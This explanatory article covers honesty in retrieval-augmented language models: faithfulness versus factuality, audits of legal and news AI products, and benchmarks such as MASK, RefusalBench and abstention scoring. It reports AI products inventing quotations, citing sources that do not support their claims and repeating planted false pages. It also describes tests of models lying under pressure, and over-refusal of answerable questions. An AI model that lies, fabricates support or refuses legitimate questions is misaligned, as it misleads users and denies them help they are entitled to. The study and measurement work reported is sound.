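# Honesty in retrieval-augmented language models: why it matters, how it is measured, and how steering compares with fine-tuning

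## Retrieval, hallucination and honesty

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. This lets a chatbot use information that was not in its training data, such as a company's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Without such documents, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned before training ended and is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. When a question falls outside it, the model often makes up a fluent answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

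Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. The search can return the wrong page, the model can fail to use the right one, and a page can contain errors. The system therefore still needs a way to respond when the documents contradict what the model learned in training, and when neither source is reliable.

### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into output probabilities, which estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks a token, adds it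 to the text and repeats the process. After the words "The institute's head is", a model might give 0.7 to the first token of one name and 0.2 to the first token of another, but the finished sentence can be false even if the system picks the more likely token.

RAG changes the text from which the model predicts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector. When a question arrived, a second network turned it into a vector too, and the retriever fetched the five or ten chunks whose vectors matched it best. A separate model, the generator, then read the question together with each chunk. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the fetched passages:

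p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

An answer scored well if closely matching passages made it likely.

Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and part of the retriever together. The usual practice now is to leave the model unchanged and paste the passages into its prompt, according to the review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A system may also rewrite the question or split it into parts, search by shared words as well as by vectors, and then rerank and trim the results. The remaining passages are the retrieved context.

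Lewis and colleagues tested how far the answer depends on the retrieved passages, using 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with a Wikipedia index from each year. With the index that matched the year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the index therefore updated the system without retraining, but the system gave outdated answers when the index was old. The model's weights still contributed some answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

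### Adaptive retrieval

In the basic design, the system searches once, before the model writes anything. This works when the question contains the words needed to find the answer. But a long answer can require information that a search based on the question would miss, and some questions need no search. Adaptive retrieval lets the system decide during generation whether to search and what to search for.

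*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called FLARE. The model first drafts its next sentence without consulting new documents. If any token in the draft has a probability below a chosen threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence with the new passages in its prompt. Otherwise, the system keeps the draft. At a threshold of zero the system never searches, and at a threshold of one it searches for every sentence. Because the draft helps to form the query, a draft that names the wrong university for Joe Biden may lead the search to return pages about that university. FLARE therefore masks the uncertain words or replaces them with a question ("Which university did Joe Biden attend?"). On four tasks with long answers, using the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, FLARE matched or beat designs that searched once or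 at fixed intervals.

Later systems let the model decide more about retrieval. Self-RAG trains the model to emit special tokens that trigger a search and grade the retrieved text. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model also chooses its queries, its sources and when to stop.

This approach depends on the signal that triggers the search. FLARE treats low-probability output as a sign of missing knowledge, but Tang and colleagues warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. A model that assigns a high probability to a former office-holder's name would not trigger a search, even though it needs one because the name is out of date.

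### Faithful, factual and honest answers

Suppose a user asks who heads a research institute. Paul Osei has replaced Ruth Keller, its longtime head, but the retriever returns an old page that names Keller. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses a similar case to separate two standards that are easy to confuse.

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the retrieved context, whether or not that context is true. The page names Keller as the institute's head, so "Keller" is faithful but false. The true answer is "Osei", which the page doesn't support. Which standard matters depends on the task. If the user had asked who heads the institute according to this page, "Keller" would be the correct reply.

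Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, but they define it differently. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts any departure from the source, even a true statement, as a faithfulness hallucination, and any false claim as a factuality hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a benchmark, treats hallucination and low factuality as separate problems. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares a rule that flags any claim the reference does not support with a rule that flags only contradictions and untrue claims. If an answer adds Osei's true date of appointment and the reference omits it, the first rule flags the answer as a hallucination and the second accepts it. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers checked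 the answers against the world or against a set of documents.

Honesty concerns the relation between an answer and the information available to the model. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the many definitions in use to two abilities. Self-knowledge is recognising what the model knows and does not know, and self-expression is conveying that knowledge faithfully, whether it comes from training or from the prompt. Researchers in this area use "know" in a modest sense. In *BeHonest* (2024), a model knows an answer if it can produce that answer correctly when researchers sample several responses.

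An honest answer can therefore be false. If the training data and the retrieved page both name Keller, and nothing suggests a change, a model that answers "Keller" has reported its evidence accurately. By the same definition, the answer is dishonest if the model can recall Osei's name but repeats "Keller" because the user seems to expect it.

### Four combinations of memory and passage

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, sort the situations of a RAG system by whether its memory and its passage are right, and assign a proper response to each. Applied to the institute, with the page varying from case to case, their scheme looks like this:

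| Model's memory | Retrieved passage | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (Osei) | Right (a current page names Osei) | "Osei", citing the page |
| Right (Osei) | Wrong (an old page names Keller) | "Osei", adding that the page names Keller and looks out of date |
| Wrong (Keller) | Right (a current page names Osei) | "Osei", on the authority of the page |
| Wrong or empty | Wrong (an old page names Keller) | "I don't know", or "An old page names Keller, but I cannot confirm who heads the institute now" |

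The table assumes that the correct answer is known, but the model doesn't have that answer. When its memory and the passage give different names, the model faces a knowledge conflict, and it can't tell from the conflict alone which side is wrong. Always trusting the passage works with the current page but fails with the old one, and always trusting memory does the reverse. The model has to use other information to choose between them, such as the date of the page, its publisher or the wording of the question.

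When the model's memory and the retrieved page are both wrong, the case is even harder if both name Keller, because they don't conflict. The age of the page is then the only sign of a problem. Dai and colleagues prescribe abstention (declining to answer). A qualified reply may serve the user better, since the page does support the statement that Keller once held the post. Huang makes the general point that withholding only the missing part conveys more than refusing the whole question.

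Dai and colleagues turned the four cases into 36,266 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" as an option. That was the right answer for about 30% of the dataset, but GPT-3.5-turbo with ordinary retrieval chose it in only 5.8% of the test questions and reached 54% accuracy overall. Their own system, which estimates how much to rely on each source before answering, raised accuracy to 78% with the same model. Its accuracy was at least 75% in each case where at least one source was right, but 51% where the correct response was to refuse. The researchers supplied the "memory" as text with each question so that all models would start from the same knowledge. The experiment therefore tests how models choose between two texts more directly than how they choose between a text and what they recall.

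### What "more confident" should mean

A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers infer it from the model's words ("I am fairly sure"), its output probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples, or its activations. These measures can differ, and they can all be high for a wrong answer. Huang notes that a model may consistently repeat a widely memorised misconception and state it with confidence. If an old page reinforces a model's old memory of Keller, the probability of her name may approach one.

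A rise in confidence is therefore useful only if the model becomes surer of its right answers and less sure of its wrong ones. Part of this is calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Li and colleagues give the usual example that answers at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

Calibration does not guarantee that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but its user cannot tell which 40 answers are wrong. Lowering the model's confidence on every question would not solve this, because the model would then decline questions it could have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal. In the institute example, the model should express high confidence when a current page names Osei and low confidence when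 its only support is an old page about a post whose holder changes over time.

Retrieval adds another ambiguity to confidence scores. The model may have every reason to be sure that the page names Keller as the institute's head, but little reason to be sure that the page is right. A single score can blur these two claims, so it has to be clear which one the score applies to.

### Where one can intervene

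Huang sorts methods for reducing hallucination by what they change. The earliest place to intervene is the prompt, where a developer can add newer pages, label each passage with its source and date, or instruct the model to abstain when the evidence is thin. These changes can have a large effect when the model lacks a fact. On FreshQA, a test that includes changing facts and false premises, adding organised search results to GPT-4's prompt raised accuracy under strict marking by 47 percentage points.

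Steering edits a model's activations while it runs, for example by adding a chosen vector. It can change how the model uses a fact it already has, but it can't supply a new one. A vector that shifts the model towards its retrieved context would help when the page correctly names Osei and the model's memory gives Keller, but it would do harm when the page is wrong and the memory is right.

Context-aware decoding adjusts the token probabilities rather than the activations. It runs the model with and without the passage and favours the tokens that the passage makes more likely. If the old page is in the prompt, the favoured token may well be the start of Keller's name, which would increase both faithfulness to the passage and factual error.

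Once a draft exists, a system can check its claims against further evidence, revise them or withhold the answer. Huang treats the decision to answer as a separate point of intervention. Revision can alter the draft's original intent. In a comparison on Natural Questions, an editor called EFEC raised the source-support score by 12.9 points but preserved the intent in only 16% of cases. Another editor, RARR, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

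All these methods are inference-time interventions, meaning that they leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on example answers, preferences or rewards. The change applies to every later question unless someone restores the old weights. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, which is unavailable for many commercial models, and Tang and colleagues warn that it can degrade the model's existing abilities. Steering requires access to the activations, while prompts and drafts need only a text interface.

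Inference-time methods differ in whether they need training data. Some use existing components directly, while others need examples to set a threshold or estimate a direction. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a well-known steering method, keeps the language model's weights fixed but uses probes to choose where to act. These probes are small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from the model's activations, and training them requires labelled answers.

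## Errors found in deployed retrieval systems

Legal publishers have sold retrieval systems to lawyers since 2023, and search engines and free chatbots now offer them to the general public. Academics, journalists and fact-checkers have audited these products from outside by asking questions, reading the answers and opening the links. The error rates they found vary widely because each team chose its own questions and definition of an error. The companies also keep changing the products, so each rate describes a product only as it was when tested.

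### How often the answers were wrong

LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters, all of which search legal databases before answering. They publicly registered 202 questions before the test, so that they could not pick only those the tools failed, and ran them between March and May 2024. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with them 85% of the time.

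| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Incomplete" answers include refusals and correct answers without a citation. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. But when Westlaw and Practical Law gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Practical Law gave many incomplete answers, largely because its database of practice guides was small.

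The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test on news with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes true answers with missing links or too little context, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes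 extra questions on local issues.

The BBC's part of the test suggests some improvement. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024 and 37% of those from mid-2025, although the first round used paid versions of some assistants. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. The answers behind that figure were by then more than a year old.

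A narrower task produced worse results. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that, in tests from February 2025, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so the tools could not always be expected to find the article, but they could have declined to answer.

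Short factual questions are easier. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells AI models, to test the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions with known answers. The AI Overviews were accurate for 85% of the questions in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's 2026 reprint of the Times article. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

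Even short answers to questions about public services can go out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. Their main weakness was outdated information. The study began in mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which also gives examples of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support rate for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Chatbots can answer with or without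 a search, so some of these errors may come from parametric knowledge rather than from an outdated page.

Chatbot error rates also need to be compared with those of search engines, which people would probably use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes this comparison using 30 questions that the American broadcaster wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The questions were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They left it wholly unchallenged less often than search engines, which failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results left stories unchallenged more often than the links did, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.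 Retrieval-backed chatbots can therefore make many errors and still be a better starting point than a page of links, at least for English-language questions about known propaganda.

### Where the answers go wrong

Some errors come from poor retrieval. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a document about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The legal tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers. They judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Practical Law and 20% from Westlaw. The tools also used documents that did not govern the question, for example because they came from the wrong court or a later ruling had overturned them. This contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending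 on the tool. The shares overlap because one answer can have several causes.

A retrieved page can be relevant to the question but outdated or false. When the BBC asked in 2025 whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer matched the article, but the article was nearly 20 years old. Anyone can also plant a false page. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and a day later Google's answer repeated the ranking. In a 2026 trial, Full Fact found that a Gemini model cited fake news articles to support false claims about King Charles.

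In other cases the system retrieves the right document but the model misreads it. Magesh and colleagues found such reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. In one, Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. Google's AI Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall's own list of members, which includes him.

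On 4 August 2026, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August. The model could hardly have learned the August total in training, so it had probably retrieved correct figures and combined them wrongly.

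A model can also add something that no source contains. When asked in May 2025 why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed quotations to a trade union and the city council. The EBU's graders could not find these quotations in the cited articles or anywhere else. Perplexity also rewrote a genuine quotation but kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU's test that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

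An answer can be correct even when its citations don't fully support it. Oumi checked whether the passages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported each sentence. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. One unsupported detail was enough to fail an otherwise correct overview. On 158 questions that Oumi ran in both late 2025 and early 2026, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

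That fall deserves some caution because it rests on a small set of questions. Oumi used its own AI model to judge whether claims were supported, and its staff checked a small sample of those verdicts by hand. Oumi also had to guess which text Google had given its model, so a claim that looks unsupported may come from another part of the same page. Even then, the user can't easily confirm the claim from the passage that Google cites.

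Finally, a product can give a wrong answer without signalling doubt. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled uncertainty in 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones, but also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to language models. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models rarely declined to answer when they lacked the information. This is weaker evidence about retrieval, since the study compared models rather than search products.

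### Why a citation can hide an error

A false claim that cites a real court case is harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can expose by looking it up. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for judging abortion laws and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The standard came from *Casey*, an earlier decision that *Reynolds* described and the US Supreme Court had since overruled. To catch the error, a lawyer would have to open the link, find the passage, notice that it relied on *Casey* and know that *Casey* had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

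Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims to check. Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system drafts its text first and then suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false have no link to a source.

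Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, claims that this is a general pattern. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics and announced the results in May 2026. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI's own AI model graded the answers, so human graders need to confirm this result.

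Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, July 2026). A familiar news brand may be enough to reassure the rest. The survey reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) linked trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. The BBC concluded in early 2025 that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even when the answer is wrong. In separate BBC research from October 2025, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

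These findings make it plausible that citations lead people to accept wrong answers, but surveys can't measure how many errors people miss. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some readers see a wrong answer with a citation and others see the same answer without one.

The best-known loss from a chatbot's error came in 2023, when a New York lawyer faced sanctions after filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case shows what a lawyer risks by not checking, but it did not involve a legal retrieval tool, and a database search would have exposed the error. Audits of retrieval products have mostly found potential harms. In the EBU's test, for instance, ChatGPT stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed a man's conviction. The BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun during the appeal. The BBC's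 grader called the answer materially unfair to the police and thought it would lead to a complaint if a journalist had written it.

### Unreliable or dishonest?

Honesty depends on the information available to the model, and an outside tester sees little of that. When a broadcaster tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in late May 2025, each answered that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. An assistant might have given this answer because its search returned an old page, it relied on outdated parametric knowledge, or it had a current page and failed to use it. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death, so it had evidence against its own claim. This does not show that the model represented Leo as pope and reported something else, because it may have failed to connect Francis's death with the question of who was pope.

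The legal tools reveal more because they list the documents they retrieve. But they do not show which passages reach the model, so Magesh and colleagues often could not tell whether the model had failed to use the decisive text or had never received it. An auditor also cannot infer low confidence from a wrong answer, because a model can be confident and wrong. These audits can therefore show that a product is unreliable and that its wording gives users little warning, but they cannot show that the model is dishonest.

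These audits also don't measure the error rate that an ordinary user would encounter. Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions, the EBU's prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the Tow Center ran each query only once, although the same prompt can produce different answers. Some of the auditors have interests of their own. The broadcasters were grading how AI companies treat their journalism, and Oumi and Forum AI are in the business of checking AI output. The products also keep changing. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the 2024 test, and Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company.

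To find out why an answer went wrong, researchers need to choose the documents the model receives or read its activations while it answers, and users of a commercial product can't do either.

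## How hallucination, honesty and confidence are measured

Researchers can check an answer against real-world facts, the documents in the prompt or the model's own belief. An answer can pass one check and fail another, as "Keller" does in the institute example. Each benchmark also needs a rule for scoring models that decline to answer, and that rule can determine which of two systems looks better.

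### Checks against the world

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. In the multiple-choice format, the model writes nothing, and researchers compute the probability it gives to each listed true and false answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets the highest probability. MC2 is the true answers' combined share of the probability. In the open format, the model writes a reply, and a second model, originally a fine-tuned GPT-3, judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. The main score is the percentage of replies that are both.

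The second mark, for informativeness, is needed because a model can avoid false statements by saying nothing of substance. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *DoLa* that a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be 100% truthful and 0% informative. The multiple-choice format prevents this by limiting the model to set answers, but that also means it doesn't show what the model would tell a user. The questions have also been public for four years, so current models may have been trained on them.

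FActScore evaluates longer answers, such as biographies. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks every claim against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. "She was a chemist, born in Lyon in 1950" contains three such claims. The score is the average share of claims that the source supports. Huang points out that the model being tested can raise this share by leaving out difficult statements, which makes the answer more accurate but less useful. Some evaluations of long answers therefore also count how many supported facts the model produced.

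Refusals distort FActScore even more. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's small Qwen 3 4B Instruct for biographies of 500 people and counted every refusal as fully supported. The model scored 79.3, although it refused 243 of the requests and only 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it wrote had support. On a second set of 500 subjects, drawn from fields such as computing and geography, it refused 85 times and scored 87.1, much closer to the 85.9% of its claims that had support. Becker and colleagues report these figures together and warn against reading a higher FActScore as better factual writing when refusals have also risen.

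### Checks against the documents

RAGTruth consists of answers that language models wrote from supplied passages, with annotations marking the spans of text that the passages don't support. Researchers mainly use it to test detectors, which are programs that flag unsupported text. The scoring has to count false alarms against a detector, because one that flagged everything would find every marked span. Huang cautions that better detection doesn't show that answers will improve, because a detector only evaluates existing text, while a system that writes answers also determines how many claims to make and when to stop.

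ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, checks whether the cited passages fully support each statement and whether each citation contributes any support. A source may back only half of a long sentence, or repeat what another citation already established. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, tests how well models answer from a long document in the prompt. Language-model judges first disqualify replies that do not properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining replies. The first step matters because a short, vague reply contains little that a judge could mark as unsupported.

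These checks don't measure whether the document is true, so a system that copies sentences word for word from an outdated page can get a perfect score.

### Checks against the model's belief

MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is designed to measure honesty separately from factuality. In one conversation, the prompt pressures the model to assert something false, for example by casting it as a company's spokesperson. In other conversations, neutral prompts ask about the same fact, and a consistent answer counts as the model's belief. If a language-model judge finds that the statement made under pressure contradicts this belief, the statement counts as a lie. Accuracy is measured separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

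Suppose one model answers "Osei" when asked neutrally but "Keller" under pressure, and another answers "Keller" both times. TruthfulQA would mark "Keller" as false for both models, while MASK would count only the first model's "Keller" as a lie.

MASK infers belief from what the model writes in another conversation, so a model that misreported consistently would pass. It counts only contradictions of that belief as lies, so evasive replies don't lower the score. It also wasn't built to test how honestly a model reports a retrieved page, a task in which the evidence in the prompt should change what the model believes.

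### Counting refusals

RefusalBench starts with questions that a supplied passage answers, then makes controlled changes so that some of them no longer have a supported answer. The change determines the right response. Graders count two kinds of error, answering when the passage does not settle the question and refusing when it does. A model that refuses everything gets every unanswerable question right, so the benchmark is informative only if researchers report both errors. A model could also learn to spot the edits rather than the missing evidence, which would not help it with the messier gaps in real search results.

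Huang gives three quantities for describing a system that may decline. Coverage, C, is the share of questions it answers. The selective error, R_sel, is the share of those answers that are wrong. The joint error is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer:

joint error = C × R_sel

Suppose we ask two systems the same 100 questions, and the documents contain the answers to 70 of them. System A answers everything and gets 70 right. System B answers 65 and gets 57 right. It abstains on 13 answerable questions and 22 unanswerable ones.

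| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 57 |
| Wrong | 30 | 8 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Coverage (C) | 100% | 65% |
| Error among answers (R_sel) | 30% | 12.3% |
| Joint error (C × R_sel) | 30% | 8% |
| Over-refusal (share of answerable questions declined) | 0% | 18.6% |
| Score at +1 right, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 40 | 49 |

A's accuracy is 13 points higher than B's, but B makes only about a quarter as many errors, and its three-way score, in the last row, is 9 points higher. B also over-refuses, declining almost one in five of the questions it should have answered. Reporting only joint error would hide this, because a system could get its joint error down to 1% or less by answering one question and declining the rest, even if that answer was wrong.

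Real systems show the same trade-off. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered 60.3% of a question set correctly and 39.5% incorrectly when using retrieval. One trained on the three-way score answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly.

### Scoring confidence

These counts treat an answer as either given or withheld, but a model can also attach a degree of confidence to it. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average of

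(p − y)²

where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

If system A assigns 100% confidence to all 100 of its answers, its Brier score is 0.30, because each of the 30 wrong answers has a squared error of 1. At 70% confidence throughout, the system is calibrated and its score improves to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it assigns 90% to the right answers and 30% to the wrong ones, the score improves further to 0.034. The Brier score therefore reflects how well a system separates right answers from wrong ones, which a check of average calibration would miss.

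The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a system no incentive to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A system can still improve its average by leaving out hard questions, so a Brier score should be reported with coverage, the share of questions answered.

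*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares three ways to estimate p, the probability that a model's answer is correct. The simplest is to ask the model, after it has answered, how likely its answer is to be correct. A second measure, P(True), shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether it is correct and reads the probabilities of the two option letters. P(IK), short for "I know", shows the model only the question, before it has answered, asks whether it knows the answer and reads the probabilities in the same way. Moon stresses that researchers must recalibrate P(True) and P(IK) on questions with known answers before treating either as a probability of being correct.

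### When guessing pays

A model that knows its chance of being right can work out whether to answer. Let that chance be p, and let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L)

Right-or-wrong grading sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero, so a guess raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being correct. The three-way score sets L at one, so a guess raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. For any other confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

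The rule explains why A and B swapped ranks. On the 35 questions that B declined, A guessed and got 13 right, or 37%. Guessing on them gains points if the threshold is below 37% and loses points if it is above. With a 3-point penalty, A falls to −20 and B to 33. With a 9-point penalty, even B scores −15, which is worse than refusing every question, because 12.3% of its answers are wrong and a 90% threshold allows only 10%.

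Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this arithmetic helps to explain why hallucination persists. Their paper, from September 2025, has two halves. One concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They show that any language model can serve as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid: it calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier makes mistakes, the model must also generate false statements, at a rate of at least

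2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − (miscalibration)

For a fact such as a birthday, the second term is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The third term tends to be small after pretraining. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern in the data lets a classifier recognise the right date. The same analysis links hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

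Retrieval can help with this half of the problem by fetching the missing date. The other half arises in later training, which should teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge the results with benchmarks that mostly give no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with a hallucination in it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The same is true of RAG systems when the search fails to settle the question.

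*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, for instance by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses 3 points. The paper recommends making this change to existing benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests would matter little next to the scores that developers already compete on.

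Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in April. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple filter: each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The filter reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

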